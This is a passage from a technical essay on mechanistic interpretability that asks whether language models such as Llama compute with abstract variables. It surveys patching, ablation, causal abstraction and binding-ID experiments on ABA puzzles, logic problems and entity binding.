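score = (logit of "hat" − logit of "pen", after patching) − (logit of "hat" − logit of "pen", before patching)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before patching "pen" has a logit of 12 and "hat" a logit of 7, so the difference is −5. After patching, "pen" has 8 and "hat" has 11, so the difference is +3. The score is 3 − (−5) = 8. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so "pen" is about 148 times as probable as "hat" before patching, and "hat" is about 20 times as probable as "pen" afterwards.

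A score of zero means the patch did not change the difference between the two words. A positive score does not guarantee a new answer. If the difference had risen only from −5 to −1, the score would be 4, but the model would still answer "pen". Shifts too small to change the answer are common when researchers patch one of many heads that contribute to the same function, so they average scores over many prompts and look for heads whose averages stand out.

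Adding a second donor prompt can distinguish heads that carry variables from heads that carry words. "Dog cup dog, hat pen" follows the same ABA rule as the receiving prompt, but its correct answer is "hat". When researchers patch a head at the end of the prompt, the patch should change nothing if the head carries the predicted variable, which is A in both prompts. If the head carries the word the model is about to output, the answer should switch to "hat". The ABB donor reverses these predictions because it has a different variable from the receiving prompt but the same answer.

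Patching experiments cannot separate every pair of hypotheses. In these puzzles B is always the second item of a triple, so "the next item is B" and "copy the second item" lead to the same answer after every patch. The two are arguably equivalent here, since only position defines A and B. In tasks where the difference matters, researchers need prompts for which the two hypotheses predict different answers.

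### Removing components

Patching shows that a component can change the answer, but not that the network depends on that component. To test for dependence, researchers use ablation, in which they disable a component and see whether performance drops. Disabling enough components will ruin any network's performance, so researchers have to compare the drop with the effect of disabling other components. Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the highest patching scores one after another, and in a control run they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers.

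A large drop shows that the network depends on a component, but not what the component does. A head that only registers where one triple ends and the next begins could be as necessary for the puzzle as one that carries a variable. A small drop doesn't rule out that the network was using the component, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite evidence that other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing one.

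### Comparing a network with a proposed algorithm

The most demanding test starts from a complete algorithm and checks whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task from research on animals and children, in which the participant judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If two diamonds are followed by two smiling faces, the answer is "yes", because the items match within each pair. If one of the faces is frowning instead, the answer is "no".

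One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two results agree. It stores each result in its own variable. Suppose the algorithm is working on the diamonds with the smile and frown, and a researcher replaces its result for the second pair with the result from a problem that has two smiles. Both variables now hold "match", so the algorithm answers "yes", which is wrong for the pictures it was given.

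Researchers then make the corresponding replacement in the network, using activations from its run on the other problem. This is called an interchange intervention. If the network also switches to "yes", it has made the error that the algorithm predicts, which satisfies the condition that a representing state can be wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

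If the two agree on all relevant swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that leaves out detail but gets the effects of interventions right. In symbols, let L be the network, H the algorithm, i a change to the network, ω(i) the matching change to the algorithm, and τ a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's. The requirement is:

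τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the matching change in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this framework as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute what they do. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation guarantees that two systems agree under corresponding interventions but does not specify where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore often also require each variable to have a separate part of the network.

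That part is rarely a set of individual neurons, because networks spread information over many of them. For example, "match" might raise the activity of two neurons by the same amount, while an unrelated feature raises one and lowers the other. The sum of the two activities then represents the variable, which neither neuron does alone. Finding that sum requires rotating the axes of the activation space. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by performing many swaps, comparing the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusting the rotation to improve the agreement. Geiger and colleagues report that a small network trained on the matching task fitted the algorithm above after such a rotation, whereas researchers found no fit using individual neurons.

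The same kind of swap can distinguish between several possible algorithms. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions about lists. In their main example, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the vector at the end of the second prompt into the first. If the vector holds Ann's position in the second list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first list. If it holds the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model will still answer "tea". An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might contain the answer itself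 rather than a pointer to it, and the researchers needed a further experiment to distinguish the two.

### Four criteria for a symbolic procedure

None of these tests on its own establishes that a network processes symbols. Together they can check four things that a symbolic procedure requires.

1. **The representation is the same whatever the content.** Whatever stands for A after "dog cup dog" should also stand for A after "lamp key lamp". Similarity analysis tests this, as do probes that researchers train on some words and test on others.
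2. **Changing the representation changes the output as the rule predicts.** Replacing A with B should produce "hat", and not just make the model less sure of "pen". This takes patching or an interchange intervention.
3. **The representation combines with new values.** A variable taken from one prompt should pick out the right word in a prompt with unrelated words, including words that played no part in locating the variable.
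4. **The steps occur in the order the procedure requires.** In the ABA puzzle, the network has to detect the repeated item, predict the next variable and look up its word, in that order. Researchers can test this by patching one layer at a time.

A shortcut can produce high accuracy, so accuracy is not one of the criteria. The networks that Li and Webb trained on tokens with fixed roles were accurate but failed the second criterion. A memorised table of answers would fail the third. The fourth rules out a network that has already found the word "pen" by some other route when the variable appears, because the variable would then result from the answer instead of helping to produce it.

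The criteria also apply beyond letter puzzles. McCoy and colleagues, for example, tested the second criterion on sentences and lists by editing role-filler pairs inside networks and checking whether behaviour changed as expected.

Real networks will meet the criteria only to a degree, which raises the question of how close a match must be. If a network matches the matching-pairs algorithm on all but a few inputs, someone could write a longer algorithm that includes those exceptions and fits perfectly. Geiger and colleagues still see reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, because it may predict behaviour on new problems better and it lets us count the exceptions as errors. A limitivist would expect a symbolic description to be the best short account of a network and still be slightly wrong.

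### Could any system pass these tests?

An old objection in philosophy holds that it is empty to claim that a physical system carries out a particular procedure. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive definition, practically any physical system implements any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If someone labeled the first state "add the units", the second "carry the one" and the third "add the tens", the rock would count as having done addition under that definition.

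David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it has parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding way, including in situations that did not arise. No one can work out from the labels on the rock what it would have done with a different sum. Interchange interventions test such what-if cases, so they might seem immune to the objection.

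Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if researchers may translate between network and algorithm in any way they like, some translation makes any algorithm a causal abstraction of any network that meets certain conditions. The network must solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, no layer may lose information about the input, and every possible output must remain reachable from every layer. Roughly, the last two conditions let a flexible enough translation relabel each layer's states to match any algorithm. When translations are unrestricted, finding one that works is therefore not enough to show that the network carries out the algorithm.

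Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible, non-linear translation, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

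One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues did this, the match became good only as training went on, and it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. They admit that they have no principled reason to prefer simple translations, and some networks do encode information in ways that a rotation would miss. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had yet found a variable encoded non-linearly in a large language model trained on text, though small networks trained to repeat sequences have such variables.

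A better response relies on the third criterion. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names absent from its training, the match was poor. A translation that works only for names from its training has probably memorised them, and it is not evidence of a variable that can hold any name.

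Geiger and colleagues go further and accept the theorem's conclusion. They say these networks do implement all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but argue that most claims of this kind explain nothing, because a good explanation has to predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces because she compares relations, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. The same standard applies to language models, and they cite work in which variables that researchers had located in a model helped to predict its answers to altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and the change could be as small as a switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

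This seems the right answer for the question of symbols in language models. Anyone who asks whether Llama follows the ABA rule wants to know whether the rule explains the model's answers, not just whether some translation exists under which the model follows it. A translation that fits an untrained network equally well cannot explain those answers. High interchange accuracy on the kind of input used to find the translation is therefore weak evidence by itself.

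### Several explanations for one network

A network might also pass the tests for more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could check nearly every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

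Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within this network (subsets of its units and connections) that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed more than 500 consistent interpretations of what its units were doing. When the researchers instead searched the network for two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly under interchange interventions. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

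Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts and controls what the network does. This view is less attractive when the dispute is about which procedure the network follows. Choosing the smallest circuit does not settle that dispute either, since they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

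A more promising approach is to test the rival explanations on more cases. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so few experiments can distinguish two accounts of it. An ABA puzzle can use almost any words in the vocabulary, and a wrong account could make a wrong prediction on each new choice of words. In line with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, although the decline stopped at about four. They also note that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to demonstrate it. In a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

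Rival explanations of a model's success on the ABA puzzle seriously weaken the case for symbolic processing only if one that doesn't use variables passes the same tests. If every circuit that could explain the success contains some state that marks two items as the same, then which circuit is the right one hardly matters for the debate about symbols.

### Effects that patching itself creates

An intervention may still produce an effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction in activation space.

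An invented network whose state consists of two numbers shows the mechanism. The first number is +1 for ABB prompts and −1 for ABA prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second controls the answer, but it is 0 for all ordinary prompts. An ABA prompt thus has the state (−1, 0) and an ABB prompt (1, 0). A patch along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together, replaces only the part of the state that lies in that direction. That part is (−0.5, −0.5) for the ABA prompt and (0.5, 0.5) for the ABB prompt. Replacing the ABA part with the ABB part adds 1 to both numbers and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer changes because, under the patch, the difference in the unused first number alters the second, which was 0 in both prompts.

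In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such cases are not necessarily illusions. A network may well store a real variable in a direction that overlaps with one that later layers ignore, so an intervention that involves an ignored direction can still identify a real variable.

*Parasite Features* shows that any two unrelated directions can cause the problem if one separates the inputs and the other steers the output, even if the model does not ignore the first or leave the second idle. The researchers invented a rule that no English speaker follows, under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Using a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "variable" in a language model that appeared to carry out this rule. Swapping in its value from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely.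 The model does not follow the rule, so the search had joined the model's record of gender to the model's control over verbs.

Their other example is more troubling for the question of symbols because it involves a step from school arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, people add the units and carry a one. If a model did the same and researchers replaced its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, it should answer 81 instead of 91. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A plain rotation had not revealed a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible translation revealed one, and replacing it produced the predicted errors.

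Further checks counted against it. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activity that supposedly held the variable, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Changing the supposed carry variable could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carrying procedure would do. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, a feature the model really uses, the two directions lined up.

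These results show that a variable can pass the interchange test, with a nearly linear translation, and still play no detectable role in Llama's arithmetic. They do not prove that Llama has no carry variable, because it might store one in a form that this method cannot find, or it might have compensated for the part that the researchers removed.

Researchers can check for false positives by running the same search for a rule that the model certainly doesn't follow, or on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success elsewhere is weak evidence. The risk is also smaller when researchers patch the whole output of an attention head, as Yang and colleagues did, because this method doesn't use a learned direction, which could combine two unrelated ones. Mixing activations from two prompts can still put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own, so the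 case for a variable is strongest when patching, ablation and tests on new words all support it.

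## Do models contain circuits that operate on abstract variables?

The best evidence that a large language model computes with variables comes from the ABA and ABB puzzles. Yang and colleagues traced how Llama solves them and found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. The first version of their study calls the model Llama3-70B. The final version, from summer 2025, calls it Llama-3.1 70B, uses larger samples, and covers more models and tasks.

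### One prompt, three stages

One prompt consists of the word fragments "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", with carets between the items and a final caret after "ixe". The model has to produce the missing item, "ks".

Symbol abstraction heads in the early layers turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and write a vector that means "same as item one", which serves as the variable A. They write the same vector at the second "ptest".

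Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict which variable comes next. At the final caret, where a third item is due, they attend to the third items of the two complete triples and copy their variable. It is A in both triples, so the heads predict A.

Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the variable back into a token. Their query represents A and matches the key at "ks", the first item of the unfinished triple, so they copy "ks" to the end of the prompt. If the examples had followed the ABB rule, the first group of heads would have written B and the retrieval heads would have copied "ixe".

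The last stage works only if the model has already linked the variable A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a vector for the variable to the residual stream at "ks", as earlier work on binding suggests.

### The evidence for each stage

Patching showed where each stage occurs. When the donor prompt had the other rule but the same answer, patching the third item of each complete triple in early layers, or the end of the prompt in middle layers, shifted the output. When the donor had the same rule but a different answer, the effect came from the end of the prompt in still later layers. The procedure requires this order. The first version of the study used only 20 prompts, but the final version confirmed the results with 200.

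Yang and colleagues then patched each of the model's 5,120 heads separately. With so many heads, some would score high by chance, so the researchers shuffled the "before" and "after" measurements 5,000 times. They kept only heads whose scores exceeded the highest score anywhere in the model in at least 95% of the shuffles. A small fraction of the heads passed.

Single heads had modest effects. The highest scores were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads and around 1 for the other two kinds. A score of 1 means the predicted answer became about 2.7 times as likely relative to the original one. Several heads therefore contribute to the variable, and no single head holds it.

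Attention patterns also fit the account. On 1,378 correctly solved prompts for each rule, symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Retrieval heads attended from the end of the prompt to the first or second item of the unfinished triple, depending on the rule. Symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the complete triples under both rules, so the information about which rule applies must be in what they copy rather than where they attend.

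Similarity analysis tests whether the heads represent variables or tokens. The table shows how strongly their outputs correlated with the patterns expected for each, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Heads | Match with variables | Match with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two kinds of head mostly produce variables and the third mostly produces tokens, as the account requires. The results for the heads' inner parts fit it less well. Symbol abstraction heads should compare tokens with tokens, but their keys matched the pattern for variables (0.62) much better than the pattern for tokens (0.22).

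Symbolic induction heads find the right place by position and copy a variable from it, so their name also slightly overstates their similarity to ordinary induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds its target by matching the preceding token, so a symbolic version might be expected to match the preceding variable. But when Yang and colleagues tested four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, they found that the heads' queries and keys reflect an item's position in its group more than the preceding variable.

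Ablation showed that the model depends on these heads. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result in the control run or with heads chosen at random. These tests used 40 prompts, up from 20 in the first version.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task. They use "sufficient" to mean only that changing the heads' outputs changes the answer in a predictable way. They did not show that the model could solve the puzzle with these heads alone.

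### Ordinary induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads, which predict variables, are mostly different from the ordinary induction heads that copy literal repeats. Some researchers had suspected that ordinary induction heads also handle abstract patterns, so the two kinds could have been the same. To find the ordinary kind, Yang and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended from a token to the one that had followed its earlier occurrence. This score hardly correlated with the score for symbolic induction heads (0.13 in the first version, 0.11 in the final one).

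Other tasks do depend on ordinary induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could no longer predict artificial token sequences better than chance after researchers disabled these heads. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. Literal copying and abstract pattern-matching therefore seem to be separate abilities that rely on different circuits.

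The correlation between symbolic induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors is much stronger, at 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the final one. A function vector represents the task that a prompt's examples define, such as "give the opposite", and adding it to another prompt can make the model do that task. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer define a task. They then insert a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

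Yang and colleagues infer that the two groups are essentially the same heads, and that a model may compute function vectors by predicting a sequence of variables. Their patching experiments on the ABA and ABB puzzles could not test whether the variables combine with new values, because the donor prompts contained the same tokens as the receiving prompts. The correlation offers some evidence on this question, because function-vector scores come from an average over many prompts with different tokens, which can carry little information about any one prompt's tokens. However, each head restored less than about one percentage point of probability. Most heads also score near zero on both measures, so the high correlation depends on relatively few of them.

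Function vectors may be less abstract than this suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. A vector that represented "antonym" in general should be similar in all three, but a relation's function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

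Opiełka and colleagues found attention heads that represent a relation similarly in every format, but most of these were not the heads that drive the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, only one head ranked in the top 50 both for representing relations similarly across formats and for its effect on the answers.

The difference affects how the vectors steer a model. In one prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty", an antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever prompt format they came from.

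This seriously challenges the view that function vectors are abstract symbols, but it does not contradict the results on ABA puzzles. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the layout fixed, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout. Llama's representation of A could be the same for every choice of tokens and still depend on the carets and line breaks. Repeating the ABA experiments with several layouts would settle whether it does.

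### How abstract are Llama's variables?

Even with a fixed layout, the outputs of symbol abstraction heads carry some information about the tokens. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model more likely approximates the three-stage procedure than carries it out exactly. In the final version, they leave the question open because of a further test. They trained a simple probe to tell from the heads' outputs whether a prompt followed ABA or ABB, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

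So part of each output represents the variable in the same way whatever the tokens are. The probe doesn't show that later heads use only this part, and if they also use the rest, the choice of tokens could affect the answer. A limitivist would expect something like this. People's reasoning also depends partly on what a problem is about.

Llama's variables were less distinct when it got the puzzle wrong, which is some further evidence that it uses them to solve the puzzle. On incorrect answers, the outputs of symbolic induction heads matched the pattern for variables less well (0.49, against 0.63 on correct answers). The drop for symbol abstraction heads was smaller, from 0.52 to 0.47.

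### Other models and other puzzles

The final version covers 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the puzzles almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The older and smaller GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA problems and none for ABB.

GPT-2's results are consistent with the claim that solving the puzzle depends on symbol abstraction heads. However, some of its heads scored highly as symbolic induction heads even though the stage that should supply them with variables was largely missing. A high patching score at the end of the prompt is therefore not enough to identify a variable.

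Yang and colleagues also tested Llama on two kinds of analogy. In letter-string problems, it had to recognize that "i j k" becomes "i j l" because the last letter moves one step forward in the alphabet, or that "j k l" becomes "i k l" because the first letter moves one step back. It solved 99% of the forward problems and 82% of the backward ones. In verbal analogies, it had to give a synonym or an antonym, and it chose correctly in 77% of the synonym problems and 88% of the antonym problems.

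The same three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks. Letter strings required an extra step, because the new letter may not appear anywhere in the problem. Patching suggests that the model first retrieves the old letter and that feed-forward layers then change it into its neighbour.

However, the heads themselves often differed between tasks. The scores of symbolic induction heads for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. Even between ABA and ABB, the scores of symbol abstraction heads had a correlation of only 0.49. Llama seems to have several partly separate circuits that work in the same way, whereas a computer runs many programs on the same processor. It is also debatable whether the heads for verbal analogies represent variables at all. The prompts differ in the relation, "synonym" or "antonym",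 and a model could represent that relation without having anything like A or B.

Replications have been partial so far. Li and Webb trained small networks on the puzzles from scratch and found three symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but neither of the later kinds of head. Their networks put the two words of the unfinished triple into separate parts of the vector at the end of the prompt. Later layers then rotated this vector or left it unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right word was in the part that determines the output. A network can thus infer a rule with variables and apply it without looking anything up.

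Webb also co-wrote the original study, so this is not an independent check. Al-Saeedi and Harma report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* that a model with only two layers can learn abstract templates through a mechanism they call an abstraction head.

### A circuit for propositional logic

An ABA puzzle requires a model to compare tokens and copy one of them. A logic problem also requires it to choose between rules and check facts. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve such problems.

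In one problem, the rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. After a few solved examples, the model has to determine whether C is true by writing a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". To produce even that first "A", it must have found the right rule and checked the facts. If the question were about E, the proof would start with "D". Changing C to E in the question therefore gives a donor prompt that requires a different rule and fact from the same text.

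The problems are harder for these models than they look. Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof for about 70% of the problems with "or", and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Both did worse on problems with "and". Gemma-2-27B was correct on 86% of a mixture of the two.

Hong and colleagues found four families of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that act in sequence. Rule-locating heads attend from the letter in the question to the rule whose conclusion is that letter, which in the example is the rule about C. Rule-moving heads carry the information to the colon where the answer begins. From there, fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts, and decision heads attend to the letter that should start the proof. One decision head put about 80% of its attention within the problem on that letter.

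The researchers also tested whether the circuit is enough by itself, which Yang and colleagues had not tested. They let 13 of the model's 672 heads process the real question and fixed all the others, from the question onwards, at the values they had in the donor prompt. The 13 heads preserved 94% of the normal logit difference between the two answers. Without either the rule-locating heads or the decision heads, the difference was about as large as normal but favored the donor prompt's answer. Without the fact-processing heads, 17% of the normal difference remained.

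The 94% applies only to the part of the computation that depends on the question, because the two prompts are identical up to the question. The experiment fixed only attention heads, so the feed-forward layers could still contribute, although separate tests suggested that they matter little here.

Hong and colleagues also tested how the first heads find their rule. Reversing the order of the two rules moves the right rule without changing the answer. When they patched in these heads' keys from a prompt with the rules reversed, the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. The heads look up the rule by its position in the text, much as a program follows an address.

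It is less clear that the circuit represents variables. The letters are arbitrary, and the heads act in the order a person might follow. But Hong and colleagues describe the heads mainly by where they attend, and acknowledge that they have not analysed the vectors in the same detail. A model could also solve problems with "or" by finding any true condition in the rule, without representing "or".

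Gemma-2-27B provides better evidence on this point because it had to handle both operators, "and" and "or". It has additional attention heads that attend to these words, and replacing the heads' activations with those from a prompt containing the other operator strongly affected the answer.

### How far the models agree

All three models have the four families of heads. They also do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, which Hong and colleagues call lazy reasoning. The circuit in Gemma-2-9B is mostly sequential, whereas some fact-processing heads in Gemma-2-27B bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly. Hong and colleagues only partially analyzed the largest model because they had limited computing power.

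Unlike the language models, small three-layer networks trained only on these problems mixed the steps together and had part of the answer ready by the second layer. They were still nearly perfect, and more accurate than any of the language models. Correct logical answers evidently do not require a circuit with separate steps, so finding one in a language model is informative.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that Hong and colleagues covered only simple implications. Chen and Yan's team tested 11 kinds of logical rule, with one or two steps of inference, on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen3 models. A typical prompt stated that A is true and B is false, defined C as "not A or not B", and asked for the value of C. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

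In all four models, early layers mainly processed the facts, middle layers the logical expression, and late layers the question. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. Late layers relied more on the original facts when the problems were harder.

Results for individual heads varied more between models. Chen and colleagues sorted heads into three roles: marking the boundaries between parts of the prompt, gathering information within a part, and looking up truth values. When they disabled the top 64 heads from each role at the same time, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, close to chance. Disabling randomly chosen heads without a role lowered it much less. In Llama, disabling the heads for any one role lowered accuracy from about 60% to 55%, so the roles were not clearly distinct. Mistral became much less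 accurate even when the disabled heads had no role.

Part of this difference may reflect how well each model could do the task. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts that a model had answered correctly, which left 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but 38% for Llama in one of the two prompt orders. Guessing would get both prompts right about a quarter of the time, so many of Llama's successes may have been luck. The results support a shared order of processing in these models more strongly than a shared set of specialised heads.

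Longer deductions are a harder test because a model has to make a choice at every step. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that write out each step in a symbolic format. The models were least certain when choosing which known fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each of these decisions, about 3% of the attention heads accounted for most of the effect on the model's choice. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more spread out.

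The examples in the prompt also showed a strategy for searching through the rules, such as exploring all the nearest conclusions before going deeper. Nguyen and colleagues found heads that were sensitive to this strategy, but the effect was weaker and varied between models. The evidence is therefore stronger for circuits that carry out single steps than for a circuit that controls the whole procedure.

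Disabling the decision heads sharply reduced accuracy on two standard tests of deduction, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell, but less, so the heads are not used only for logic. Without these heads, the models could still write derivations in the correct format, but the reasoning in them was wrong.

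## How do models keep track of which value belongs to which variable?

Yang and colleagues assumed that Llama links the variable A to "ks" before its retrieval heads look the word up. Other researchers have studied such links directly, using prompts like "Ann has the cup, Bob has the pen. Who has the pen?"

This is a case of the binding problem. The model has to work out from the prompt that Bob has the pen, and keep that link in its activations. Storing the words alone is not enough, because they would be the same if Ann had the pen and Bob had the cup. The link can't come from the weights either, because nothing in the training data connects this Bob to a pen.

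A computer program keeps track of values in a variable store, which links each variable name to an address in memory. The lookup works the same way for any value and any number of variables, and assigning a new value erases the old one. Language models have something like addresses, but their lookups are less exact, and there is little evidence that they erase old values.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. If Ann has the cup and Bob has the pen, Ann and the cup would share one tag, and Bob and the pen another. The model would then identify who has the pen by matching the pen's tag to a person's.

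Their main task stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They supposed that the model, usually LLaMA-30B, simply adds the tag to the vector for the word:

vector at "France" = vector for France + first tag

vector at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + second tag

If so, researchers can find the difference between the tags without knowing either one. They average the vectors at the second country over many prompts and subtract the average at the first country. The countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags without changing the countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that was correct for the original text.

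| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most informative because the second swap restored the correct answers. If the first swap had merely damaged the model's activations, the second would have made things worse. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

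The tags also work when moved to other values. In a version of the task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (one in three). They then inserted tags from other tasks. Tags from questions about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Tags from prompts that named both people before either country raised it to 87%, so a tag does not just mark words that occur in the same sentence. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and Li and Webb found it in small networks trained on varied artificial data.

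A binding ID is much like a computer address, because it leads to a value without depending on what the value is. Unlike an address, though, it can match partially. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs binding IDs that were too similar, the model did little better than guess between them. They also found that a model didn't use binding IDs in a multiple-choice format that listed the options before the question. Instead, it stored each option's letter and text together in one place.

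### Pointers and addresses

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags largely record order of mention. It identified a small part of the activation space that encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing this part changes which items the model binds together. This can be consistent with another result from Feng and Steinhardt, who made the vectors for two people appear to have traded places in the text and saw almost no change in the answers. A tag that means "second person mentioned" can stay with Bob's vector even after researchers change that vector's apparent position.

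Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B uses these order tags to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In the mechanism, which they call a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as an order tag. It places one copy, the address, next to content it may need later, and the other, the pointer, at the position where it has to answer. An attention head at that position uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key, and when the two match, it copies the content to that position.

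In one experiment, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. A second story, the donor, reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the donor prompt into the original. Doing this after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. There the vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was given.

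This is the closest known counterpart in a large language model to a program following a pointer. It also resembles the pointers in Kriete and colleagues' simulated prefrontal cortex. Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They suggest that models learn lookbacks because the story comes before the question, so it helps to label information in a way that makes it easy to find later.

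### Three routes to the same answer

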